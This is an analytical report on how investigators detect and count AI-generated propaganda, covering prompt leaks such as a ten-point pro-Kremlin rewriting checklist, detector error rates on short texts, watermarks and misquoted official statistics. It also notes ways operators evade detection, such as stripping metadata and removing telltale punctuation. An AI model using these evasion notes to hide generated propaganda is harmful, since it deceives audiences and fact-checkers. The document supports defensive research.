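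AI companies can sometimes find an operation before it publishes anything. Anthropic said it may see one on Claude "while the operation is still being built", WDBO reported. But each company sees only how its own models are used. In another case from OpenAI's February report, a user, likely in Russia, wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT and asked it for prompts to use in Gemini, Google's model. Only Google would know what the user made there. Anthropic likewise saw the Bangladeshi user's requests for image prompts but not the pictures, which probably came from another company's model.

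Operators who lose an account with one AI company can also move to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the service that Anthropic had exposed that spring to "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Neither company could have made the connection from its own records. A tip from OpenAI later helped Anthropic find the Kenyan marketer.

Cooperation from AI companies doesn't help when operators run a model on their own computers, because no company has the prompts. If the Chinese user's reports were true, the "cyber special operations" relied largely on such models. OpenAI noted the irony that the operators who attacked American AI in June had used ChatGPT, and said it couldn't determine why. These operators may be a careless minority. An operation's absence from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports is therefore weak evidence that it didn't use AI.

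### Checking the companies' findings

AI companies rarely publish full chat logs. They have some good reasons, such as protecting users' privacy and not teaching operators how they were caught. But readers see only the prompts a company selected, and can't look for others that point to a different explanation.

Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's claim about the six tweets from the Rybar batch. Anyone who finds the tweets can confirm that they exist and that six accounts posted them, but the public pages don't show that one prompt produced all six. To test that, someone outside OpenAI would need the original output and its timestamp. The company could give these to independent researchers without publishing them, much as Twitter and Meta shared data on the pro-American accounts in 2022.

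Evidence from another company is the next best check. OpenAI's investigation of the articles about Africa began with a lead from Meta, and some of the Facebook pages that carried the material listed administrators in Russia. Meta removed those pages under its own rules, which makes it less likely that OpenAI had misread its user's prompts.

Technical details can also help other investigators. For the LKM network, Anthropic published sample domains and an identifier that the sites shared because someone had set them up together. Investigators can use these to test whether the supposedly independent newsrooms belong to one network, but they still have to take Anthropic's word that Claude wrote the articles.

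## Identifying AI-generated content without the AI company's records

One of the fake French news sites in the CopyCop network published an article about Ghislaine Maxwell that began with a ten-point checklist in English. The second point read "Rewrite in French: Yes." Readers didn't need an AI company's records to see that a language model had produced the page. Most AI-generated content contains nothing so obvious, so investigators usually have to work with weaker clues. From strongest to weakest, they are:

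| Clue | If it is present | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt leak | A model almost certainly produced at least part of the text | Almost no evidence of human authorship, since most AI text contains no leak |
| Watermark or signed provenance data | A particular company's tool very probably made or edited the file | Little evidence, since many tools add none and uploading a file can remove it |
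| Detector score | AI use is more likely, by an amount that depends on length, language and type of content | Good evidence if the detector rarely misses such content, otherwise little |
| Impression of style | A reason to look for better evidence | None |

### Prompts left in published text

A prompt leak is an instruction to a model, or a model's remark about its instructions, that someone publishes by mistake. Leaks happen when nobody reads the text closely before publishing it. They exposed AI use on John Mark Dougan's site DCWeekly. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which covers CopyCop among other operations, found that AI had made the operations faster and larger but that their content was still low quality.

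Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, searched for leaks in 2,646 French articles from 84 Storm-1516/CopyCop sites, dating from December 2024 to December 2025. VIGINUM and Recorded Future had already linked the sites to the campaign, partly through their servers, so the open question was how the operators produced the text. Icard and colleagues found leaks on 50 of the 84 sites. The Maxwell checklist is the most informative of them. In shortened form, the model's instructions were:

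1. Extract the article.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different, but keep the substance and the characters.
4. Don't mention other media.
5. Condemn Emmanuel Macron.
6. Condemn Volodymyr Zelensky.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the article mentions them.
9. Write about Vladimir Putin positively.
10. Don't write about people the original doesn't mention.

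Next to each instruction, the model had written whether the article complied. Under the fourth, it listed sources it had removed, including *Le Point* and Britannica. The original didn't mention the French economy, but the model had added some criticism of it. The resulting article, which was about Maxwell, praised Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision".

The checklist shows that an AI model was told to rewrite someone else's article, and that whoever wrote the instructions wanted to help Putin and hurt Macron and Zelensky. It doesn't identify that person or the model. It comes from a single article, although Icard and colleagues believe the operators applied the same instructions throughout. The best evidence for this is that 115 articles contain a model's comments on its task, such as a note that the original did not mention Macron. These comments suggest a standing instruction about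 Macron, but not necessarily all ten points on the checklist.

Besides these 115 articles, Icard and colleagues counted 81 in which the model seemed to adopt an assigned identity, and 42 with stray English. The three groups total 238 articles, or 9 percent of the collection. But they used another language model, Qwen3.6, to find and classify the leaks, and had no human-checked labels to test it against, so nobody knows how many leaks it missed or how many ordinary passages it flagged by mistake.

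Some of the published examples are doubtful. The assigned identities came mainly from one site, where the author often claimed to be an expert with more than 30 years of experience, as a human columnist might. One example of stray English is "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", which is standard text in WordPress subscription boxes. Icard and colleagues describe their figures as approximate. A few people could read all 238 flagged articles in several days and at least remove the false alarms.

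Finding no leak is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Without the assigned identities, Qwen3.6 flagged 157 articles, about 6 percent. If AI had produced every article and leaks occurred at random at that rate, a single article would have a 94 percent chance of containing no leak, and a site with 25 articles, the median in the collection, would have about a one in five chance. The 34 sites without leaks may therefore have used AI as much as the others.

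### Recycled sentences and missing quotations

Icard and colleagues also compared the CopyCop articles with 2,385 articles from 12 sources, supplied by the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. In nearly 10 percent of the CopyCop articles, more than half the sentences also appeared in another CopyCop article. The figure for the newspaper articles was 2.5 percent.

This overlap is good evidence that someone recycled material. Icard and colleagues count it as evidence of AI generation, but people can copy and paste too. A model that rewrote every article afresh might repeat fewer sentences than a human editor who reused text.

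Other differences fit the checklist. On average, 11 percent of the sentences in a CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32 percent in a newspaper article. This is what one would expect from an instruction not to mention other media. The CopyCop articles were also vaguer and more negative.

But the newspapers are a poor match for the CopyCop sites, because they are mainstream journalism and the sites are propaganda. A human propagandist's articles would probably differ from the newspapers in many of the same ways. Propaganda articles that VIGINUM had identified in 2023 also cited fewer sources than the mainstream press did. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of AI from those of political intent. Human-written pro-Russian articles in French on the same subjects would make a much better comparison.

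### Testing which model wrote the articles

Recorded Future had concluded that CopyCop's operators ran versions of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta that anyone can download, on their own servers, and it named three likely versions. Icard and colleagues tested this claim with a method called RAIDAR, which assumes that a language model asked to rewrite a text makes fewer changes if the text is AI-generated than if a human wrote it. AI-generated text already resembles what the model would have written, so there is less to change.

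They gave each article to a model with a request such as "Polish this text in French", and measured how similar the new version was to the original:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Suppose an original has 2,000 characters, its rewrite has 1,800, and the edit distance between them is 500. The similarity is then 1 − 500/2,000 = 0.75, while an unchanged text would score 1.

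Icard and colleagues averaged the scores over seven differently worded requests and repeated the test with seven models. If one of the suspected models had written the CopyCop articles, it should have changed them less than it changed the newspaper articles.

| Model | Suspected beforehand | Changes to CopyCop articles, compared with newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and two uncensored Llama 3 versions | Yes | Fewer |
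| Mistral | No | Fewer, with the largest difference |
| Zephyr, which is based on Mistral | No | Fewer |
| Qwen | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma | No | More |

All three suspected models behaved as predicted, which is consistent with Recorded Future's claim. But by the same reasoning, Mistral would be an even stronger candidate. Icard and colleagues conclude that the operators used Llama 3 models and potentially Mistral models too. They also say that the test may be detecting something the two families share, in which case it can't tell them apart.

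The method does not easily explain why Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more than the newspaper articles. If the CopyCop articles are AI-generated, a model from an unrelated family might change both sets equally, but there is no obvious reason for it to change the CopyCop articles more. Something other than AI authorship must affect the scores, and the difference between propaganda and journalism is an obvious candidate.

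The differences were also small. Whether an article came from CopyCop or a newspaper explained only about 2 percent of the variation in similarity between articles, so one article's score is nearly useless for deciding who wrote it. Researchers could check whether the test can identify a model at all by having each of the seven models write French articles and counting how often the test gives the right model. That would take a lot of computing, since the existing test needed an average of 95.5 hours of processor time per model.

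Icard and colleagues write that the leaks, the overlap and the rewriting test together leave "little room for an alternative account". The leaks alone justify most of that confidence. The overlap and the rewriting test add little to the case for AI use, and the rewriting test is only weak evidence that the model was Llama 3.

### Text detectors

A detector is software that estimates whether AI produced an item. Some text detectors, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable a passage is to language models. Others are trained on many examples labelled as human-written or AI-generated. Both types are less reliable on short texts, which is a serious problem for anyone investigating social media posts.

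Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three detectors of the first type on passages of 10 to 200 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens are about 150 English words. The human passages came from Wikipedia, news and product reviews, and two small open models supplied the AI ones. Binoculars did best:

| Length | AI passages found, with a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of human passages of that length | Human passages wrongly flagged, with a threshold set for 200 tokens |
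|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 tokens | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 tokens | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 tokens | 59.1% | 6.8% |

On a 10-token post, a flag from Binoculars would only double the odds of AI use, and the lack of a flag would hardly change them. At 200 tokens, a flag would multiply the odds by about 12.

The right-hand column shows the danger of tuning a detector on long passages and then using it on short ones. The score is an average over tokens, and averages of fewer tokens vary more, just as 10 coin tosses are more likely than 200 to come up 70 percent heads. When a passage is a quarter as long, human scores spread about twice as widely. In theory, a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of human passages then flags about 12 percent. Another detector erred in the opposite direction, because the typical human score also shifted with length. It flagged only 1 percent of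 the shortest human passages but missed even more of the AI ones.

Janga and Zhan recommend that detectors return no verdict when a text is too short. If a detector had to find at least 80 percent of AI passages, none of the three detectors studied could give a verdict at any length tested.

Detectors that learn from examples can do much better. *SPADE* (2026) introduces one that scored 0.982 on 75-token passages from a benchmark, compared with 0.787 for Binoculars and 0.5 for guessing.

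Such results may not carry over to real operations. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Telegram and Reddit users in 17 languages, then trained detectors on the imitations. The best detector scored 0.97 on other imitations, but on posts from real AI-run Twitter accounts none scored above 0.72, and Binoculars scored only 0.55. Even this test may have been too easy, because earlier researchers had found those accounts through messages that revealed their use of AI, and operators who delete such messages may take more care over the rest of their posts.

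Detectors also perform differently across languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that an open version of the Pangram detector caught 72 percent of AI texts in an English benchmark but only 36 percent in a collection of texts in other languages. Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, caught 71 percent of the same non-English AI texts. That collection included Russian and German but not French or Spanish, and its AI texts were generated by models from 2023, so the figures don't show how well either detector would do on the French CopyCop articles.

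Rewriting AI-generated text generally makes it harder to detect. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports a significant drop in detection accuracy for text from the Chinese model DeepSeek. Detectors also disagree about text that people and AI wrote together. Visokay and colleagues found that open Pangram flagged 94 percent of one set of co-written English essays and scientific texts, while Binoculars flagged 34 percent. Either result could be reasonable, depending on whether co-written text counts as AI-generated.

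In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. With only 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. The human texts also came from a public benchmark that the detectors' developers could have seen.

The two detectors agreed less on real newspaper articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared them on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 as human-written and 10 of the other 500 as AI-generated. At least one detector was wrong about each of these 118 articles, but we can't tell which without knowing who or what wrote them.

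When two detectors agree, the second adds less evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes. Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the AI texts that open Pangram had missed, but only 4 percent of those open Pangram had caught, so using both would come close to counting the same evidence twice.

### Why many flags can be wrong while the total is right

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when most of the posts are human. Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 posts are AI-made, and the detector finds 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 2 percent of the human posts. It would flag 450 AI-made posts and 190 human ones.

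| | AI-made | Human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 190 | 640 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,310 | 9,360 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 640 flags, 190 (about 30 percent) are wrong. A flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 90/2 = 45, but many flags are still wrong because human posts outnumber AI-made ones by 19 to 1. If the investigator published all 640 account names, about 190 people would be falsely accused. The lack of a flag is more reliable here, since only 50 of the 9,360 unflagged posts are AI-made.

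The investigator can still estimate the total. If p is the true share of AI-made posts, the detector will flag 90 percent of that share and 2 percent of the rest:

0.064 = 0.90 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.05

So the investigator can report that about 500 posts are AI-made without being able to name them.

This works only if the error rates are right for these particular posts. If the detector actually flags 4 percent of human posts, the same 640 flags mean that only 2.8 percent of all the posts are AI-made. If it flags 6.4 percent of human posts, there may be no AI-made posts.

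Real error rates can differ from the advertised ones by more than that. Visokay and colleagues set open Pangram to flag 1 percent of human text, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI-generated text. It flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the bilingual ones. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 such pages, so the high rates were mainly due to the detector, not the pages.

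Visokay and colleagues used these old pages to measure the false positive rate for each kind of website, then used those rates to correct their later totals. Investigators of an influence operation could do something similar with posts from before 2022 on the same channels or similar ones. For example, a news channel's old posts would show how often the detector wrongly flags its house style.

Several flagged posts from one account are also weaker evidence of AI use than they seem, because the errors may share a cause. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered on particular websites, probably because the detector reacted to the sites' templates. Similarly, if an unusual sign-off triggers the detector, it may do so in every post that contains it.

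### Watermarks and provenance data

Some AI companies mark what their models produce. Google's SynthID changes images, video, audio and text in ways that people don't notice but Google's software can detect. C2PA, an industry standard, instead attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. If the signature is valid, nobody has altered the record since it was signed.

A watermark or C2PA metadata can be strong evidence that a particular company's tool handled a file. But people also use AI tools to retouch real photographs, so a watermark doesn't prove that the scene is invented. C2PA metadata can also support a photograph's authenticity if the camera signs the file at capture, though someone could still use that camera to photograph an AI-generated image on a screen.

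A missing mark is much less informative than one that is found. According to Sightengine, a company that sells detection software, C2PA records are usually stored as metadata, which popular platforms automatically remove when users upload an image. SynthID doesn't depend on metadata, but many generators don't use it, especially the ones people run on their own computers. Text watermarks work by slightly favouring some words over others. Like text detectors, they are weak on short passages, which, as Janga and Zhan point out, contain too few words for the pattern to show.

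A video without an AI label may still be AI-generated, because platforms sometimes fail to label AI content even when their own parent company made the generator. Indicator's *YouTube stops hiding its AI labels* reports that YouTube, which Google owns, had failed to label half of the test videos made with Google's Veo.

Visible logos are easier to find and fake. AFP's *Weinende Soldaten, angebliche Desertion* shows the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, on a fake video of soldiers deserting in Ukraine, where it helped viewers recognise the fake. But operators can crop a logo out, and someone trying to discredit a genuine video could paste one on.

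### Operation Overload's images

Operation Overload, also called Matriochka, is a pro-Russian campaign that impersonates news organisations and emails its fakes to journalists and fact-checkers. In 2025, CheckFirst and Reset Tech, a non-profit in London, examined images from the campaign that claimed to show Muslim migrants rioting and setting fires in Berlin and Paris. They traced several to Flux, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that Sightengine's detector gave a 99 percent likelihood that Flux had made the images, and that the researchers produced close look-alikes by giving Flux prompts such as "angry Muslim men".

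The 99 percent is the software's score, and it doesn't mean that the detector is right 99 times in 100 on images like these. Naming the generator is harder than recognising an AI image. *AI-generated image of a person walking* (2026), a results page from the rival detector AI or Not, gives an image an 81 percent score for AI and lists ChatGPT as the most likely source, followed by Stable Diffusion and Flux. The image has a visible Gemini watermark. If the watermark is genuine, the software correctly recognised an AI image but named the wrong generator. Such a mistake is a good reason to ask for a test of Sightengine on images whose origin is known, though it doesn't show that Sightengine was wrong about Flux.

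The look-alikes show that Flux could have made the pictures. To show that Flux was a more likely source than its competitors, the researchers would need to give the same prompts to other generators and, ideally, have someone match the results to the pictures without knowing which generator made each one. The pictures contained no metadata. Black Forest Labs told *WIRED* that it builds in provenance metadata, but the operators or a platform could have removed it, so its absence neither supports nor undermines the claim about Flux.

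Flux is probably a reasonable guess, then, but it is much less certain than an exact match in an AI company's records would be. Even a correct guess wouldn't identify the operators, because anyone can use Flux. It also wouldn't show that the campaign used only Flux, since OpenAI has found other operators who seemed to combine several companies' models.

For *AI-powered propaganda*, the research group Debunk.org also tested images from campaign emails it had received, using an experimental analysis platform called MAAM. It concluded that most of the content was fully or partly fabricated. The images were real political material, unlike most benchmark images, but nobody knew beforehand which were AI-generated, so the result doesn't show how accurate the platform is. "Fabricated" also doesn't necessarily mean AI-generated, since a collage with a stolen logo can deceive people without any AI.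 CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* allows for both kinds of fake, describing the campaign's as "often AI-generated or deceptively edited".

The way researchers select posts can also affect how much AI they find. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* used AI-generated voice-overs as one of several signs that a post belonged to the campaign. This is a sensible way to find posts, but it made posts with AI voices more likely to enter the sample, so the sample isn't a fair measure of how often the campaign uses them.

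### Finding the original

For voices and videos, the original recording is often better evidence than a detector score. In February 2025, Operation Overload published a video in which Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, seemed to urge Germans to riot and vote for the Alternative for Germany. The footage came from the university's official YouTube channel, where Bourdon was talking about a science prize. Gilbert reports that the operators had cloned her voice. Comparing the two videos proves that someone replaced the sound, but doesn't by itself prove that they used AI, since a human impersonator could have recorded the new words.

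An earlier copy can expose a false claim in the same way. Indian news outlets used a picture of a crowd waving British flags to illustrate an anti-immigration protest in London on 13 September 2025. Annie Lab's *False* (2025) found that someone had posted the picture two weeks before the protest, so it can't show that event. The picture also included something resembling the Arc de Triomphe, which is in Paris, and Annie Lab judged it "likely" AI-generated. That wording is fair because the evidence for AI use is weaker, since an ordinary photo montage could also put a Parisian monument in London.

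### Judging by appearance

A misplaced monument is still a useful clue, but some other visual errors no longer are. Investigators used to look for extra fingers and misspelled protest signs. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, hands are no longer a reliable sign and some generators now produce flawless lettering. Someone who relies on such mistakes will catch only images made with the oldest tools or by the most careless operators, and may conclude that the rest are real.

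Readers do no better with text. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) cites a study of election disinformation in which people could tell AI from human text only 42 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Olejnik suggests looking for accounts whose tone and politics stay unusually consistent, because small models he ran on ordinary hardware kept very consistently to their assigned personas. To use this as evidence, investigators would need to know how consistent real users are, since many committed partisans also sound the same in every argument.

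People can also mistake genuine material for AI-generated content. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and several news organisations had filmed and photographed them from other angles. An investigator with a suspicious crowd photo should look for other photos and footage of the event before running a detector, because matching pictures from unconnected photographers are much harder to fake than a single image.

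## What published counts of AI use measure

Photographs from other angles can settle whether one crowd scene is genuine. Governments usually want to know something broader, such as how much of the propaganda aimed at their country involves AI, and whether the share is growing. Several published figures seem to answer this. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), OpenAI and Taiwan's National Security Bureau have all published totals, and EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists five false stories that circulated widely in Europe. But they count different things, and only two of the figures below are shares of a known total:

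| Count | Unit | Who looked | How they decided that AI was used | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEAS: 147 in 2025 | Incident | EEAS analysts | Their own coding, with examples but no stated test | 540 incidents they documented |
| OpenAI: "over 40" by October 2025 | Network of banned users | OpenAI's investigators | The company's own records | Nothing |
| Taiwan: over 510,000 in early 2025 | "Controversial" message | The National Security Bureau | No AI share reported | Nothing |
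| Storm-1516: 453 in 2025 | Fabricated website | EEAS analysts | AI use wasn't the criterion | Nothing |
| EDMO: one or two in autumn 2026 | Widespread false story | More than 40 fact-checking organisations | Fact-checkers' judgment | Five stories |

### The EU's 147 incidents

The EEAS reported that 27 percent of its 540 incidents in 2025 involved "AI-related TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures), and that such incidents had increased by 259 percent. EEAS gives the numbers behind that rise as 41 incidents in 2024 and 147 in 2025, and the arithmetic is right:

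147 / 540 = 27.2%

(147 − 41) / 41 = 259%

The EEAS had counted 505 incidents in its previous annual report, so the share involving AI rose from about 8 to 27 percent. The larger total explains very little of the increase in incidents involving AI.

The EEAS's count of 147 incidents involving AI does not show how much of the content AI made. The EEAS defines an incident as a deceptive action made up of pieces of content and the techniques behind them, and it recorded about 43,000 pieces of content in 2025, or roughly 80 per incident. If each of the 147 incidents contained a single AI-made item, AI would have produced about 0.3 percent of the content. If AI made everything in them, and they were of average size, it would have produced 27 percent.

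The EEAS gives examples of AI use, but the evidence for them varies in strength. It is strong for Falsos Amigos, a network of about twelve websites linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The file names of several site icons contained prompts for the image generator DALL-E, and error messages and other prompts appeared on the pages. Paperwall, a Chinese network of fake news sites, is a much weaker example. The EEAS discusses it under the heading of AI use, but acknowledges that there is "no clear evidence" that language models translated its articles. The signs it lists are fast republication, poor translation and leftover source text, all of which an ordinary script and an old translation program could produce.

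"AI-related" may also cover more than using AI. The EEAS's overview of the subject includes "LLM grooming", flooding the web with text in the hope that language models will learn from it. An operation could do that with articles written entirely by people.

In the foreword, Kaja Kallas writes that AI-generated videos and images "have become the new norm", but the analysts recorded no AI in 73 percent of incidents. Kallas could be right if the analysts missed most AI use, but then the 27 percent figure would be too low. The EEAS describes its data as a selective sample and doesn't claim that they represent overall trends. The 259 percent is therefore the growth in AI incidents that its analysts documented, and actual AI use could have grown much more or much less.

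### How 147 became 540

Later reports left out these caveats and sometimes got the number wrong. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU’s Information Space* (2026) counts all 540 incidents as involving AI, up from 180 the year before. The EEAS's figures for the previous year were 505 incidents, 41 of them with AI. Since 180 is exactly a third of 540, someone may have read that AI incidents had tripled and divided the wrong total by three. Odessa Journal's *EU warns of rising foreign information attacks, focus on Ukraine and NATO* repeated both numbers and called the incidents "AI-enabled".

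Another Ukrainian state body, the Center for Countering Disinformation, reported that 147 of the 540 cases involved AI, according to UNN's *Russia is increasing the scale of AI-powered attacks*. This makes carelessness a more likely explanation for the intelligence service's version than a Ukrainian effort to exaggerate the threat. UNN's introduction changed the meaning slightly by describing the cases that involved AI as "created using AI". 112.ua's *540 Russian Info-Manipulation Cases Recorded by EU* also got the AI figure right, but its headline attributed all 540 cases to Russia, while the EEAS had attributed 29 percent.

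Anyone who compared the intelligence service's mistaken figure of 540 with the correct 41 for 2024 would conclude that AI incidents had increased thirteenfold in a year. Accurate percentages can also mislead without the underlying counts. A rise of 259 percent from 41 incidents is 106 more incidents, most of which could have come from a few busy operations. CHOICE, which covers China's activities in Europe, quoted the 27 and 259 percent correctly but took them as a sign that AI use had become routine.

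### OpenAI's forty networks

In an October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it had "disrupted and reported over 40 networks" since February 2024. This total includes every kind of network that broke its usage policies, not just influence operations. Of the report's seven case studies, three were about hacking, one was about scams, and one was about people apparently linked to the Chinese government who wanted, among other things, proposals for monitoring social media. The other two, "Stop News" and "Nine-emdash Line", were influence operations. If every report had the same mix, about 11 of the 40 networks would be influence operations, but there is no reason to expect the mix to stay constant.

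OpenAI can be much more certain than the EEAS that an operation involved AI, because it has the prompts. But by definition, every network OpenAI finds used its models, so its count doesn't measure what share of influence operations use AI.

The total also depends on how OpenAI searches and what it decides to ban. OpenAI says a "meaningful share" of the activity it investigates falls into a grey zone, where a request to translate a text or modify some code could be innocent or part of an operation. Investigators therefore look for patterns across an account's behaviour, and more investigators will find more patterns. They also need a rule for operators who return after a ban, as those behind "Stop News" did. Counting each return as a new network would make it look as if the number of operators were growing when the same ones were coming back.

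### Taiwan's "controversial" messages

Taiwan's figure is the largest of these counts and the least informative about AI. In April 2025 the National Security Bureau sent parliament a report on Chinese "cognitive warfare". Reuters saw a copy and described it in *Taiwan says China using generative AI to ramp up disinformation* (Lee, 2025). The bureau had detected more than half a million "controversial messages" so far that year. It said separately that the Chinese Communist Party had been using AI tools "to assist in the generation and dissemination" of such messages. Neither Reuters nor the Taipei Times (2025), which gave the total as more than 510,000, reported how many were made with AI.

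Later accounts merged the two statements. Wang wrote in *Generative Propaganda Explained* that the bureau had reportedly detected more than 500,000 "AI-generated or manipulated posts", and linked to Reuters as a source. The OECD's monitor, which uses news coverage to log harm from AI, classed the story as an AI incident under the title *China’s AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Taiwan* (2025). The classification is defensible given the bureau's statement about AI tools, but "AI-driven" suggests a much bigger role than "assist" does. A count of the monitor's incidents therefore partly measures how journalists and the monitor's software worded things.

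The bureau's broader series raises a different problem, because nobody outside it can tell what makes a message "controversial":

| Period | Messages | Suspicious or fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.329 million | |
| 2024 | 2.159 million | 28,216 |
| 2025 | 2.314 million | 45,590 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 442,652 | |
| Early 2025 | More than 510,000 | About 3,600 |
| Early 2026 | 860,000 | About 13,000 |

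According to *Taiwan says China is redoubling efforts to undermine democracy with disinformation*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the bureau didn't define the term in its report on 2024. A true statement or a sincere opinion can be controversial. By January 2026, Focus Taiwan (2026) was calling the 2.314 million items from 2025 "disinformation", which implies that someone had found them to be false.

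Some evidence suggests that totals like this include a lot of ordinary discussion. Taiwan's defence ministry separately counted about 1.5 million posts for 2024 on five themes, such as doubts about the United States. It presented them as patterns of Chinese cognitive warfare but gave a coordination rate of only 19 to 31 percent, depending on the theme. The ministry and the bureau may use different methods, so those rates can't be applied to the bureau's messages.

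The Taipei Times (2025) exaggerated the growth when it wrote that disinformation had "doubled" in 2024, since the figures it printed show a rise of 62 percent. Between 2024 and 2025 the number of messages rose by only 7 percent, but the Taipei Times (2026) reported that the number of fake accounts in the bureau's data rose by 62 percent. Operators may have spread their messages over more accounts, or the bureau may have become better at finding them.

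In April 2026 the Taipei Times (2026) reported 860,000 "disputed messages" and described them as "produced using generative artificial intelligence". Read literally, this means that every message was made with AI, but the article does not explain how the bureau could have established that. The sentence more likely combines the total with a general remark about AI, as Wang's did a year earlier.

### Fake news sites and false stories

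The EEAS counted 453 fabricated websites in five networks that Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the "Macron bonus" page, used for German, American, French, Moldovan and general audiences. It counted sites because they were fabricated, whether or not AI wrote their text, so 453 is not a count of AI-made news sites. They include copies of real media sites and fake campaign pages, which someone could make without AI. Many of the operation's sites do publish press articles rewritten by AI. The prompt leaks that Icard and colleagues found show that AI text is common on its French-language sites, but they don't provide a number for all 453.

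The number of sites is also a poor measure of the amount of content. Portal Kombat, the pro-Russian "pravda" network, had 101 websites in 2025, fewer than a quarter as many as Storm-1516, but published about 10,000 articles a day. Aggregators mostly copy or translate other people's articles. Paperwall added 108 domains, again without clear evidence that a language model had translated the articles. Registering another hundred domains is cheap, and a jump in the number of sites may reflect only an afternoon of work.

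EDMO's list, published on 20 October 2026, is more recent and covers individual stories. One of its five widespread false stories was "AI generated content" about floods in Nepal and Tibet. Another was "misleading or AI generated content" that seemed to show Ukrainians being forcibly taken to the front. AI was therefore involved in one or two of the five, depending on whether it was used in the second story. EDMO chose stories that spread widely, so the list can't show how often AI appears in false stories that hardly anyone saw. The stories also may not belong to influence operations, since some people post fake disaster videos to earn advertising money.

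### Why counts can rise when use does not

Investigators find more hostile activity when they monitor more. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, identified 174 hostile actors in 2025, up from 110. In its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, it said the growth in cybercrime it observed was partly a real trend and partly a result of its own expanded monitoring. Taiwan's bureau had an automated monitoring platform by April 2025. Software that scans twice as many posts could find twice as many "controversial" ones even if China's activity stayed the same.

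Analysts may also get better at recognising AI. Suppose AI was used in about 205 of the incidents each year, and EEAS analysts recognised it in 20 percent of these in 2024 and 70 percent in 2025. They would have recorded 41 incidents in 2024 and about 144 in 2025, almost exactly the reported rise, even though use hadn't grown. Such a large improvement in one year is unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out, or rule out a smaller improvement that explains half the rise. Detectors that wrongly flag human work would also add cases.

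Definitions tend to widen as a subject becomes important. An analyst who ignored a synthetic voice-over in 2023 might record it in 2025 because colleagues now want to know about AI. Translation is especially hard to count consistently, because operators used machine translation long before ChatGPT, and the same act may start to count as "AI use" once they switch to a chatbot.

How analysts divide up an operation can matter even more. An operation that releases 60 videos in a year, each with a cloned voice, could be counted as one case or 60 incidents. If its operators adopt voice cloning in January, a count of operations using AI rises by one, while a count of AI incidents might rise by 60. Elections can also raise incident counts. Nearly half of the incidents the EEAS counted followed particular events, and Moldova, which held parliamentary elections, was the target of 94. If operations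 that already used AI were more active in 2025, the number of AI incidents would have risen without any other operation adopting AI.

AI use probably did grow in the operations that the EEAS follows. The best evidence is how particular operations changed. Operation Overload and Storm-1516 moved from generic AI voices to cloned ones, and Spamouflage, which had relied on badly edited pictures of Chinese dissidents, began making AI-assisted videos that impersonate them. Following the same operations over time removes much of the uncertainty caused by changes in who was searching where, though it doesn't show how fast AI use grew overall.

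### How counts can miss growth

Some of the same counts could also be far too low. An operator who uses AI to write status reports or debug a posting script leaves no trace of it in the posts. Wang, who worked with researchers in Taiwan around its 2024 presidential election, says they had expected many vicious deepfakes but found subtler uses, such as many paraphrases of one message and translations into Taiwanese idiom. A tally of political deepfakes would have missed nearly all of this. Identical posts and mainland Chinese vocabulary used to give such campaigns away, so AI can remove the evidence that an investigator would have counted.

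Operators also learn what investigators look for, which is probably why some now remove em dashes. If leaked prompts and telltale punctuation become rarer, a count based on them may fall even as AI use rises.

A yes-or-no label also hides increases in how much AI is used per incident. An incident with one AI-made logo in 2024 and one with 500 AI-written comments in 2025 each add one to the total. Once nearly every incident involves some AI, the share can hardly rise, even if AI does much more of the work.

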